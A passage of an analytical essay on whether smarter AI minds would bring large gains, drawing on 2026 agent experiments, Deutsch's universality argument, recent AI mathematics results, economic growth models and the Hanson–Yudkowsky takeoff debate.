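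These explanations have very different implications for the returns to cognition. If culture would have been useful earlier but evolution had not selected for it, the human jump came mainly from a change in what evolution selected for. But if culture only became useful once brains were good enough, steady improvements in brains led to a sudden and enormous gain, and steady improvements in AI might do the same.

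Ngo also doubted that developers would avoid oversights like evolution's. Most AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them. Someone who had only seen animals without advanced culture would probably not have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. Researchers may also be unable to train directly for the abilities they want, and so have to train for easily measured tasks and hope that those abilities follow.

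He gave a 50% chance that simple changes could make animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that developers would continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. One reader pointed out that Christiano's argument seems to need both to be true, which is only about 15% likely if the two are independent. Ngo had still moved only slightly towards expecting very fast progress, because the debate was by then several steps away from the original question.

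Another reader objected that developers don't have to be especially clever for Christiano to be right. They only have to keep judging systems by how useful they are, which evolution never did. This seems correct, and it means a source of usefulness is less likely to be neglected for long in AI than in evolution. But developers could still miss one, since they can only select among the systems they think of building.

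### Do AI agents build on each other's work?

Developers train language models on a large part of what people have written, so a new model begins with much of human culture. But Kulveit pointed out that if someone explained something new to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and then opened a new conversation, the model would not remember it. This resembles the loss of learning at death that Pope described. *Agora* (2026), which presents a system for AI agents that do research, addresses a similar problem, noting that later sessions struggle to reuse findings left in a transcript or a temporary workspace.

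Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much knowledge survives when one agent hands over to another. He built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. An agent that doesn't know the rules fails, but one that has read a 300-character summary of them almost always succeeds. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each left a 300-character note for the next.

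All six models that Liu tested learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after four lives, and for the other two, about as well as it had after three or fewer. The agents were good at keeping a rule once one of them had written it down. But some rules take several lives to work out, and an agent that has seen only one life leaves out observations that will matter later because it doesn't know which ones will.

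Liu then tested three models in the worlds where each had lost the most, giving every new agent the complete record of all earlier lives. These chains did as well as a single agent. In another test, the next agent still got only a short note, but the note's writer could read the full record. The two strongest models then recovered 70% and 82% of the loss, so most of the loss had come from writing summaries of summaries.

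People usually have to rely on something like the notes because they can't hand over a complete record of their experience. Yet in an earlier experiment by Tessler and colleagues, chains of people who left each other messages about unfamiliar video games did about as well as individuals with unlimited lives. The games were different and each person had two lives, so this doesn't show that people are better than AI agents at passing on knowledge this way. The advantage AI agents get from sharing complete records would also shrink in larger projects, because one agent can easily read the record of eight short games but not that of a million agents working for a year.

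When agents do share well, they often benefit by not repeating each other's work. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) compared one agent that worked through 500 questions with ten agents that shared their successes and the rules they had drawn from them. The ten agents reached a 62% success rate after 50 questions each. Sharing divided the experience among them but did not reduce the total they needed.

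In *AutoScientists* (2026), six research agents worked without seeing each other's results. Five of them found the same first improvement to a language model, and the group used about a third of its budget on duplicate work. Different agents later made different improvements, which nobody could combine. On a measure of prediction error that started at 0.998, the best agent ended about 0.006 worse than the full team that shared results, so sharing helped only a little.

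Agents that build AI models can also pass on a partly trained model, which people can't. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents worked to improve a language model and could copy each other's saved versions. For the first 15.8 hours, they read each other's files but left no notes and didn't copy each other's versions. Then a notice arrived, and the first agent fetched a teammate's version 56 seconds later. Of the 32 versions they evaluated after hour 84, 28 built on training by all four agents. They could tell which versions were worth building on because a set of tests scored each one.

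Automatic checking also made accumulation possible on EinsteinArena, an open website where AI agents work on mathematical problems and can see each other's solutions and discussions. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports new records on 11 of the site's 15 problems. One was the kissing number in 11 dimensions, which is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The best known arrangement had been 593 spheres. One agent took another's nearly valid arrangement of 594, found a better way to shrink the overlaps, and noticed that many of the resulting values were close to whole numbers. Making those values whole numbers gave a valid solution. Agents then extended the method to 604 spheres.

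Knowledge did accumulate here, because later agents started from what earlier ones had found. It is hard to tell how much of the progress came from sharing, because the website had no comparable group of agents that worked alone. Some of the other records were also improvements only in the sixth or seventh decimal place.

A large population of agents is not enough to accumulate knowledge. *Superminds Test* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that 98.4% of the posts it used as tests got no comments. The agents' joint accuracy on difficult questions was 0.14%, about a hundredth of what one leading model achieved alone. A likely reason, given in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), is that the agents kept no lasting memory of what they read there. In the simple formula, Moltbook had a very large N but a c close to zero.

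Agents did better in *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world where they had limited lifespans and resources but could leave texts that outlasted them. Later agents revised and extended earlier texts, creating branching lines of descent. Some populations developed much further than others. In *EpiCon* (2026), a memory that different models could share raised average test scores by 1.7 to 4.9 points.

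None of these gains comes close to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. That fits Pope's view, since a model that has learned from most of human writing has already had the largest benefit of culture. But the experiments lasted only a few lives or a few days, while human culture built up over thousands of generations. If each generation passes on 99% of what it knows, knowledge takes about 70 generations to get halfway to its limit, so short experiments could easily miss most of the eventual gain.

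Liu's results also bear on whether better minds still matter once knowledge can accumulate. The strongest model he tested, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 2.21 out of 5 in a single life with no information, slightly more than the weaker GPT-6 Luna scored in its later lives with a complete memory of the earlier ones. In the chains, where both models could leave only short notes for their successors, Astra averaged 4.12 and Luna 1.87. Both had also learned from human writing, but Astra made much better use of the same opportunity to build on earlier knowledge.

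## Is human understanding already general enough that smarter minds would add little?

Shared knowledge may not explain all of humans' lead over chimpanzees, because chimpanzees seem unable to think about some things, such as the number 37. A chimpanzee that knew everything other chimpanzees knew would still not understand that number. So part of the lead may come from humans having more general minds, and a mind more general than ours might have a similar lead over us.

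But generality could be another threshold that humans have already crossed. If a mind can understand anything that has an explanation, it can't become more general, and only its speed and memory can improve. Yudkowsky pointed out that this threshold and the accumulation threshold could together explain most of the human lead, so larger brains or better algorithms would explain little of it.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

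The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes the best-known case for this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that all progress comes from good explanations. *Book Review*, a blogger's summary of the book, defines these as explanations that account for what people observe and are hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes because a goddess is sad fails this test, since another god with another grievance would work as well, whereas an explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is hard to change because it must also explain why Australia has summer when Europe has winter. Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can create any possible explanation.

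The idea draws on the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless paper tape by following a short table of rules. One such machine might add numbers and another might sort them. Turing proved that a single machine can imitate any of the others if its tape also holds a description of that machine. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, except that their memory is limited. A cheap phone can therefore run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and storage.

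According to the Church–Turing thesis, a universal machine can carry out any step-by-step calculation, and it seems able to simulate the laws of physics as well. Even very simple systems can be universal, such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbors are on. All universal machines can do the same tasks and differ only in speed and memory, while machines below the threshold of universality can do only certain tasks.

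Deutsch uses this to answer the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed or memory, we can add both with computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper. If they lack something that no amount of computing could supply, he argues, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural.

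Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), set thousands of years in the future, uses a similar idea. As Yudkowsky describes it, the book assumes a "General Intelligence Theorem", under which any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable. This is why Egan's future has human-level minds running on fast computers but no superintelligences. His characters can still fail to understand one another, as when a visitor to a remote research station can't follow a bet between two of her hosts because her translation software finds no analogy for the stakes. If the theorem holds, she could understand the stakes once she learned the background.

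### Can someone simulate a genius without understanding him?

Yudkowsky thought the case for a threshold of generality was much weaker than the case for a threshold of communication. Many people have tried and failed to learn linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and he suspected that some never could. If one of them were immortal, never got bored and had an endless paper tape, they could simulate von Neumann's whole brain by hand by following rules. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person simulating him would not, because their own brain still couldn't represent it in a useful way.

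Philosophers draw the same distinction when they discuss John Searle's Chinese room, where someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The standard reply to Searle is that the whole system may understand Chinese even though the person inside does not.

Yudkowsky says that an immortal mouse would also be past the threshold of universal computation, because most complex systems are. If so, that threshold can't be what put humans ahead of other animals. Deutsch needs a separate threshold for creating explanations, and Turing's proof doesn't show that one exists or that humans are past it.

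A defender of Deutsch can answer that people come to understand things by guessing at explanations, criticizing them and inventing new concepts, not by simulating someone else's brain. Someone who fails at linear algebra may have had too little time, too little interest or a bad teacher. Once somebody has found a useful concept, others can learn it, which is why ordinary students can use the calculus that Newton had to invent. A smarter mind that discovered a powerful new concept could teach it to us.

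This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the claim of universality very hard to test, because a defender can blame any failure to understand something on a lack of time or interest.

Yudkowsky also described a higher threshold, which a mind would cross if it could quickly give itself a suitable way to represent almost any solvable problem. An AI that could rewrite its own source code might do this, but humans can't. He granted that one could describe humans as 1% of the way over a threshold of what it is possible to think about. But he found it much harder here than for communication to argue that the first 1% brings most of the gains.

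### Why cost could matter more than reach

Even if Deutsch is right, minds that can understand the same things may need vastly different amounts of time to do so. Yudkowsky estimated that the human brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and a neuron can fire about 100 times a second. If a person simulating von Neumann's brain with a pencil needs one second to work out the effect of each firing at each synapse, simulating one second of his thought takes 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

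A good concept can make a similar difference. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with ten things to try at each step. That makes 10^20 possible sequences. A concept that rules out seven of the ten options at every step leaves 3^20 sequences, or about 3.5 billion. If a mind with the concept can search all of those in an hour, an equally fast mind without it would need more than three million years to search all 10^20. A mind a million times faster would still need over three years without the concept.

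The defender can reply that all of this concerns speed and memory, and that universality doesn't require minds to be equal in either. People can also borrow a computer's speed, and anyone who learns the concept can do the search in an hour too. That is true, but somebody has to find the concept first, and a mind better at finding such concepts could be enormously more productive. A defender who replies this way also gives up the conclusion that smarter minds would add little, because universality concerns what a mind could eventually understand, not how much a better mind could get done in a year.

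### Is there much left to find?

Smarter minds would still add little if there were little left worth discovering. Yudkowsky called this an "end of science" scenario, in which a mind at about the human level can understand nearly everything useful that the physical universe allows. He thought it was the main plausible reason to say that humans have already had most of the gains from generality.

Every future technology that people can now imagine, such as machines that build things molecule by molecule, seems understandable with human powers of abstraction. Yudkowsky did not consider this strong evidence that human understanding is already general enough, because people can only list technologies they are able to imagine, and those would seem understandable in any case. A similar list drawn up in the eleventh century would have left out most of the technology we use today.

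David Deutsch's book argues that the quest for knowledge is infinite, according to Scientific American's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*. If so, universal explainers will never run out of things to explain, and minds that explain things faster will always be worth having. His view is therefore a poor basis for the claim that smarter minds would add little, even though the claim's main premise comes from him.

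Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* says it is delusional to hope, as Deutsch does, that science will keep making the world more comprehensible. Better minds would not help much if progress in understanding stopped because we ran out of important things to discover, but they might help a great deal if it stopped because the remaining discoveries were too hard for us. A slowdown in science would look much the same in both cases.

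If thinking better or with fewer resources brings large gains anywhere, it should do so in pure mathematics, which needs no experiments. Particle physicists have to wait for accelerators and astronomers for telescopes, but Yudkowsky described theoretical mathematics as limited only by how fast mathematicians think.

### What AI has done in mathematics

AI has brought large gains in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. One of the latest was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved it in November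 with the company's Claude models.

So people had not been close to finding everything valuable in mathematics. It is harder to say whether the AI systems succeeded because they are more general than mathematicians or because they can put in more effort at lower cost.

AI models can now solve open math problems cheaply enough that a company can try thousands and publish the ones that work. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. They estimate that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which would cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that in August the company had found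 new results on ten problems for about $2,000 in total.

But the models did not succeed simply by thinking for longer than people had. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so someone talking at 150 words a minute would need between two weeks and ten months of full-time work to say 1 to 20 million tokens. Mathematicians have spent much longer than that on many famous problems. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by checking many cases, so the models did not mostly succeed that way either. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a similar share of AI results on the 300 most discussed problems, about a fifth, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

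Part of the explanation may be memory. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favorite tricks, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found the trick, along with two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. But the trick was already in print, and the model's contribution was to apply it successfully where nobody had tried it. A model trained on almost all of mathematics has a big advantage in making such connections, and Deutsch could count that advantage as memory.

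It is also possible to solve a problem without understanding it. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, argues that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that AI companies will produce true-or-false verdicts so fast that nobody does this work. If they are right, a count of solved problems overstates how much people's understanding of mathematics has grown.

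The declaration does not say that people are unable to understand what AI systems find. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson leaves open whether the relevant mathematicians will understand the new ideas in all 372 papers, but he has no doubt that if they did, they could use them to do all sorts of new things. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, and that this is already true of some human work. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, and no individual can fully absorb it.

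The proof of the Riemann hypothesis will be a test of Deutsch's view. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), Alpöge announced the proof in four pages and published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. At ten seconds a line and 40 hours a week, reading it would take about 23 years. The obstacle there is time and memory, and much of a formal proof is routine steps that a mathematician would leave out. If experts can find the main ideas and teach them, the proof will fit Deutsch's view. A proof that the best mathematicians still could not understand after years of work, even with an AI to explain it, would be real evidence of a mind more general than ours. It is too early to know whether any of the 2026 proofs are like that.

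### Discovery and research outside mathematics

Progress has been much more uneven in other fields. For *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined public records of discoveries and found that discoveries of software security flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six flaws in 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. Mathematics had sped up only somewhat when they wrote in August, but the results from October and November have made that finding out of date.

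Seven series of records show no clear acceleration in the improvement of algorithms. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013 from better software alone, with no sign of a recent rise in that rate. Another series tracks the best proven upper limit on how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. The exponent in that limit has fallen only from 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010, and humans proved every improvement.

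Cunningham and Rush offer several possible reasons for the difference between fields. People may have spent far more money on using AI to find security flaws, AI companies may be keeping improved algorithms secret, some fields may have better data, and some may suit language models better. Only the last reason bears on how general the models are. Easy checking can't be the whole explanation, because a computer can test a faster algorithm or a stronger chess program about as easily as it can check a proof.

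The research group Epoch AI provides more direct evidence on generality, because it tested models on its own staff's work instead of problems with a known form. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in the first round scored 65% on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, graded by the standards the group applies to people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the second round Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the group's standard for its employees on any task.

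In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. More speed or memory would not obviously fix these faults, so in this kind of work the models seem less general than the people they were compared with. The faults may not last, since the best score rose by 17 points between reports published about three weeks apart.

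The 2026 evidence therefore gives little reason to think that today's AI systems can understand things people can't. But the same kinds of model have settled problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, so a mind can add a great deal without being more general than ours.

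## What does economic history say about adding more minds?

People's brains are no larger than they were 12,000 years ago, but there are about 2,000 times as many people, with far more knowledge and much better tools. Because brains have stayed nearly the same, economic history is direct evidence about the returns to adding minds, knowledge and tools, but only indirect evidence about the returns to better brains.

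### More people, more inventions

A larger population has more potential inventors, and an invention takes the same effort to make however many people use it. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) combines these ideas with Thomas Malthus's claim that a population grows to the number its technology can feed. In the model, everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people improve technology at twice the rate. Better technology then feeds more people, who invent more.

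If this is right, a population's growth rate should rise in proportion to its size. That is much faster than exponential growth, in which the rate stays the same however large the population becomes. Kremer's figures for world population do show a rising rate over most of history:

| Period | Growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000–10,000 BC | under 0.00073% | over 90,000 years |
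| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 0.037% | about 1,900 years |
| AD 1–1600 | 0.073% | about 950 years |
| 1960s | 2.0% | about 35 years |

Kremer also found a natural experiment in the rising seas at the end of the last Ice Age, which separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. These regions had almost no contact until about 1500. If more people make more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometer, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Tasmania had simpler technology than the mainland, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The five regions ranked in the same order on these measures as they did by land area, which would happen by chance once in 120 times.

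The experiment is weaker evidence than those odds suggest, because there were only five regions and they differed in more than size. The Old World, for example, had more large animals that people could domesticate. Also, when Kremer set the model to match the Old World, it predicted less than a sixth of the real population density of the Americas.

A population that grows like this becomes infinite on a definite date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and gave the date as Friday, November 13, 2026. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the biologist Joel Cohen says that the exact day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The curve was fairly accurate until about 1993, but it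 did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. When the date passed, the population was just over 8 billion.

The curve stopped fitting the data because better technology no longer led to faster population growth. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether people had become worse at inventing things.

### One long acceleration or a few jumps?

As people get richer, total economic output becomes a better measure of growth than population. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) modeled world output since 10,000 BC and estimated that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The model includes random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries, but it still predicts that output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047.

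Roodman does not take this prediction literally, since infinite output is physically impossible. He reads it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, so output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. The prediction also conflicts with recent experience in rich countries. Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with very little change in the rate.

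Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides the same history into eras, each with its own steady rate of growth. These are the figures from the version of the model that he prefers:

| Era | Time for output to double | When it became the main source of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
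| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The industrial figure is the model's growth rate once industry has fully taken over from farming, a transition that is slow in the model. Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He suggests that a faster kind of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density, which would explain why growth stays steady for so long and then jumps.

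Growth became more than a hundred times faster with each new era. If that happened again, output would double every one to three weeks, or within days according to a later version of Hanson's paper. This is a bold forecast from two or three past jumps, and Hanson says the evidence supports it only weakly. In the preferred model, the next era should have begun by 1996, but output took from 2000 to 2019 to double and showed no sign of approaching a doubling every 6.3 years.

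Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the early data are too poor to show a smooth acceleration in growth. He traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The better archaeological data he examined fit smooth acceleration slightly worse than the alternatives. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but thinks this could have been a single transition rather than part of a much older trend.

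Christiano accepted much of this in a long reply to Garfinkel. He noted that it would matter a great deal if the population estimate for AD 1 were off by a factor of 1.5, and that the real error could be larger. If there were 255 million people then, rather than 170 million, the growth rates before and after that date would be 0.042% and 0.047%, and most of the apparent speed-up would disappear. But the data since 1500 are much better, and Christiano argued that they show continuous acceleration and that a series of three steady eras fits them very badly.

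In his reply to *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman argues that any lasting tendency for the growth rate to rise with the size of the economy is enough for runaway growth, even if the rise is not strictly proportional. He found it quite plausible that growth had sped up in episodes, partly because the economy in 1820 was already larger than his own model predicted. But he added that past episodes do not rule out another, and Hanson had predicted one.

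Holden Karnofsky had used accelerating growth to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he reexamined the data, and his best guess was that they fit that pattern reasonably well but ambiguously. That seems fair, since the early record can't distinguish one long acceleration from a few jumps. Either way, growth became much faster as people and knowledge accumulated, which would be surprising if the returns to adding them had been falling sharply all along.

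### How many researchers does steady growth need?

Over the last century, economists have had much better data on how much research people do and what comes of it. They often describe the relationship with this equation:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how much it improves in a year. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.41 times as fast. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology improves.

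In Kremer's simple model, λ is 1 and β is 0, so a fixed number of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they add the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage. If β is above 1, the absolute amount shrinks too.

Suppose λ is 1, β is 3 and technology is improving by 2% a year. If the number of researchers never changes, the rate falls to 0.5% after 50 years. To keep the rate at 2%, the number of researchers has to rise with the cube of technology, so each doubling of technology requires eight times as many. At 2% a year, technology doubles about every 35 years, so a country that starts with 1,000 researchers would need 8,000 after 35 years, 64,000 after 70 and 512,000 after 105. If λ were 0.5, each doubling would require 64 times as many researchers.

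Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for this pattern in several industries and in the American economy as a whole. They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. They then divided each field's growth rate by that number to get what they call research productivity.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that doubling the density of components on computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. In the mid-1980s, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with a gain of more than eight years of life per 100,000 people, compared with little more than one year by 2006. Across the whole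 economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing steadily.

Chip density has grown far faster than the rest of the economy, so returns to chip research have held up much better, even though these figures can make the two look almost equally bad. Chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers needed for a doubling rose 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the one before. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2 for chips. Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3 for the whole economy, where each doubling takes eight times as much research as the last. Returns to research therefore differ greatly between fields, even when ideas are getting harder to find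 in all of them.

Steady percentage growth may also not be the right standard. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an early version of the work by Bloom and colleagues, questions it. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages, across countries and periods. If so, a falling percentage growth rate is normal and does not by itself show that ideas are harder to find.

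Measuring progress in absolute rather than proportional terms makes a large difference for chips. A doubling today adds about as many components to a chip as all the earlier doublings put together, so each researcher now adds far more components than in 1971. The choice matters less for the whole economy. The absolute yearly gain in productivity has risen far less than 23-fold, so research has become less productive by that measure too.

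The equation can't show how much of the decline comes from harder ideas and how much from duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, 18 times as many researchers do only about four times as much useful research. The split between the two causes would matter to someone who could make the existing researchers think faster, but not to a government that can only hire more people.

In Kremer's model, growth accelerated because better technology also produced many more people. Growth can accelerate this way even if each doubling of technology takes eight times as much research. Suppose land accounts for a third of the value of production, which Kremer considers a generous estimate. Doubling the level of technology then allows the population to grow eightfold before people are as poor as before. The extra people would exactly make up for ideas getting harder to find, and growth would be steady. If land accounts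 for a quarter, the population can grow 16-fold, so research effort rises faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and growth accelerates. Roodman likewise concludes that growth in total output can speed up even while the returns to research fall.

In rich countries, greater wealth no longer speeds up population growth. Growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s as people became much richer. Research effort has kept rising largely because a growing share of workers do research, and that share can't rise forever. AI could restore the old loop, since companies can build computers much faster than people can raise children. Economists have begun to apply the same equation to AI research.

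### What can the past show about better minds?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how to use this history in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began with tools that people use to improve other tools. Sometimes a set of tools improves together very quickly, but these bursts usually run out, and he counted no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to improve its tools in secret until it can take over most industries, and asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

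Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who realized in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team used its own inventions in its work, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse they had ever seen. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier and better than almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

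He also thought that it had become harder for one group to keep the gains from new technology to itself. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry spread to many groups, mainly because information leaked between them. On this view, AI systems would improve as part of an economy in which everyone trades with, copies and learns from everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not do enough to improve the people designing the next set. In the debate, he said the important difference is how quickly the output of a process becomes an input to it, and that this explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He also thought that including farming set too low a standard for a list of great innovations that had the first animal brains and the first human brains on it.

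This is part of a more general objection to extending historical trends. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past data can break down when a policy changes, because they depend on how people behaved under the old policy. Yudkowsky made the same criticism of forecasts based on economic growth, because people have never been able to use their gains to improve their own brains. He asked readers to imagine chip designers whose minds run a million times faster than ours, so that a year of thought takes 31 seconds. Someone who extends the old trend would still expect the next generation of chips to take well over a year.

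A supporter of Hanson can answer that people have often found ways to think better without changing their brains. Writing, arithmetic, universities and computers made researchers more productive, who used them to invent more. None of their inventors got far ahead of the rest of the world. The million-fold designers would also have to wait for factories to make each new chip, and they might need the thousands of small improvements from other people that Engelbart lacked.

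Yudkowsky is right that the old trend need not continue, and the history of population gives a clear example. The trend that von Foerster extended broke within decades because the link between better technology and more children changed. A new link between better technology and better minds could change the trend just as much in the other direction. The size of the change would depend on how much each improvement in the designers adds to their research, and on how fast ideas in their field get harder to find. In the past, that rate has ranged from slow for chips to very fast for the economy as a whole.

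Hanson's evidence is stronger on who benefits from growth than on how fast growth could be. He forecasts an economy that doubles within weeks, which is far from a continuation of the recent past. He and Yudkowsky disagree less about whether growth could become very fast than about whether a single project could achieve it alone. Farming and industry are good precedents for gains that spread, but they are weaker precedents for AI if its developers can keep their improved systems secret and use them to make the next ones. Most AI companies, however, still depend on chips, data and published ideas from others.

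### More minds, faster minds or better minds?

Throughout economic history, people increased cognition mostly by adding minds, the option Yudkowsky ranked lowest. He argued that science scales better with time than with people, because discoveries build on one another.

In the research equation, this is the effect of a λ below one. A million researchers working for a year and 10,000 working for a century both put in a million years of work. If λ is 0.5 and ideas do not get harder to find, the smaller group makes ten times as much progress. If λ is 1, the two groups make equal progress. Nobody has measured λ precisely enough to say how large the difference is.

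Some figures fit the idea that adding more people brings diminishing returns. Hanson cites the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who reported in 1963 that the number of American engineers doubled every 10 years and the number of important discoveries every 20. So it took four times as many engineers to double the discoveries. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of duplicated work from the effect of problems getting harder, and most engineers are not trying to make important discoveries.

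Making every researcher think ten times faster would avoid the losses from duplicated work, because the same people would do the same steps in the same order. But it would not make ideas easier to find or speed up experiments. If a project takes ten months of thought and two months of laboratory work, even infinitely fast thinking would make it at most six times faster. A larger group can run more experiments at once, so adding researchers may help more than speeding up their thinking in fields where people spend most of their time waiting for results.

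Yudkowsky's best-known evidence against relying on more minds is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated player in the world, played over the internet against a team called the World. More than 50,000 people took part, voting on each move after discussing it online and hearing from several strong young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves. The team played much better than most of its members could have alone, so having more people did help, but Yudkowsky saw the result as a sign of how poorly human brains combine.

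Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the World's online discussions during the game. Kasparov could use his opponents' analysis as well as his own, but they could not see his, and Yudkowsky accepted that this made the game much weaker evidence. The game would be weak evidence about speed in any case, since both sides had plenty of time for each move. It is at most evidence that an exceptional player can outperform a large group of weaker players who choose their moves by voting. A group with a better way of deciding might have won.

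Adding people raises the ability of the best mind, but only slowly. Since the end of the Ice Age, the population has grown 2,000-fold, from about 4 million to 8 billion. If ability follows a bell curve, the ablest person among 4 million should be about five standard deviations above average, and the ablest among 8 billion about 6.3, a difference of about 20 IQ points. Economic history therefore contains no test of what a mind well beyond that range could do.

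## What does more compute buy in machine learning?

With artificial neural networks, unlike with brains, developers can build one design at several sizes, train each version with a known amount of compute, and compare the results.

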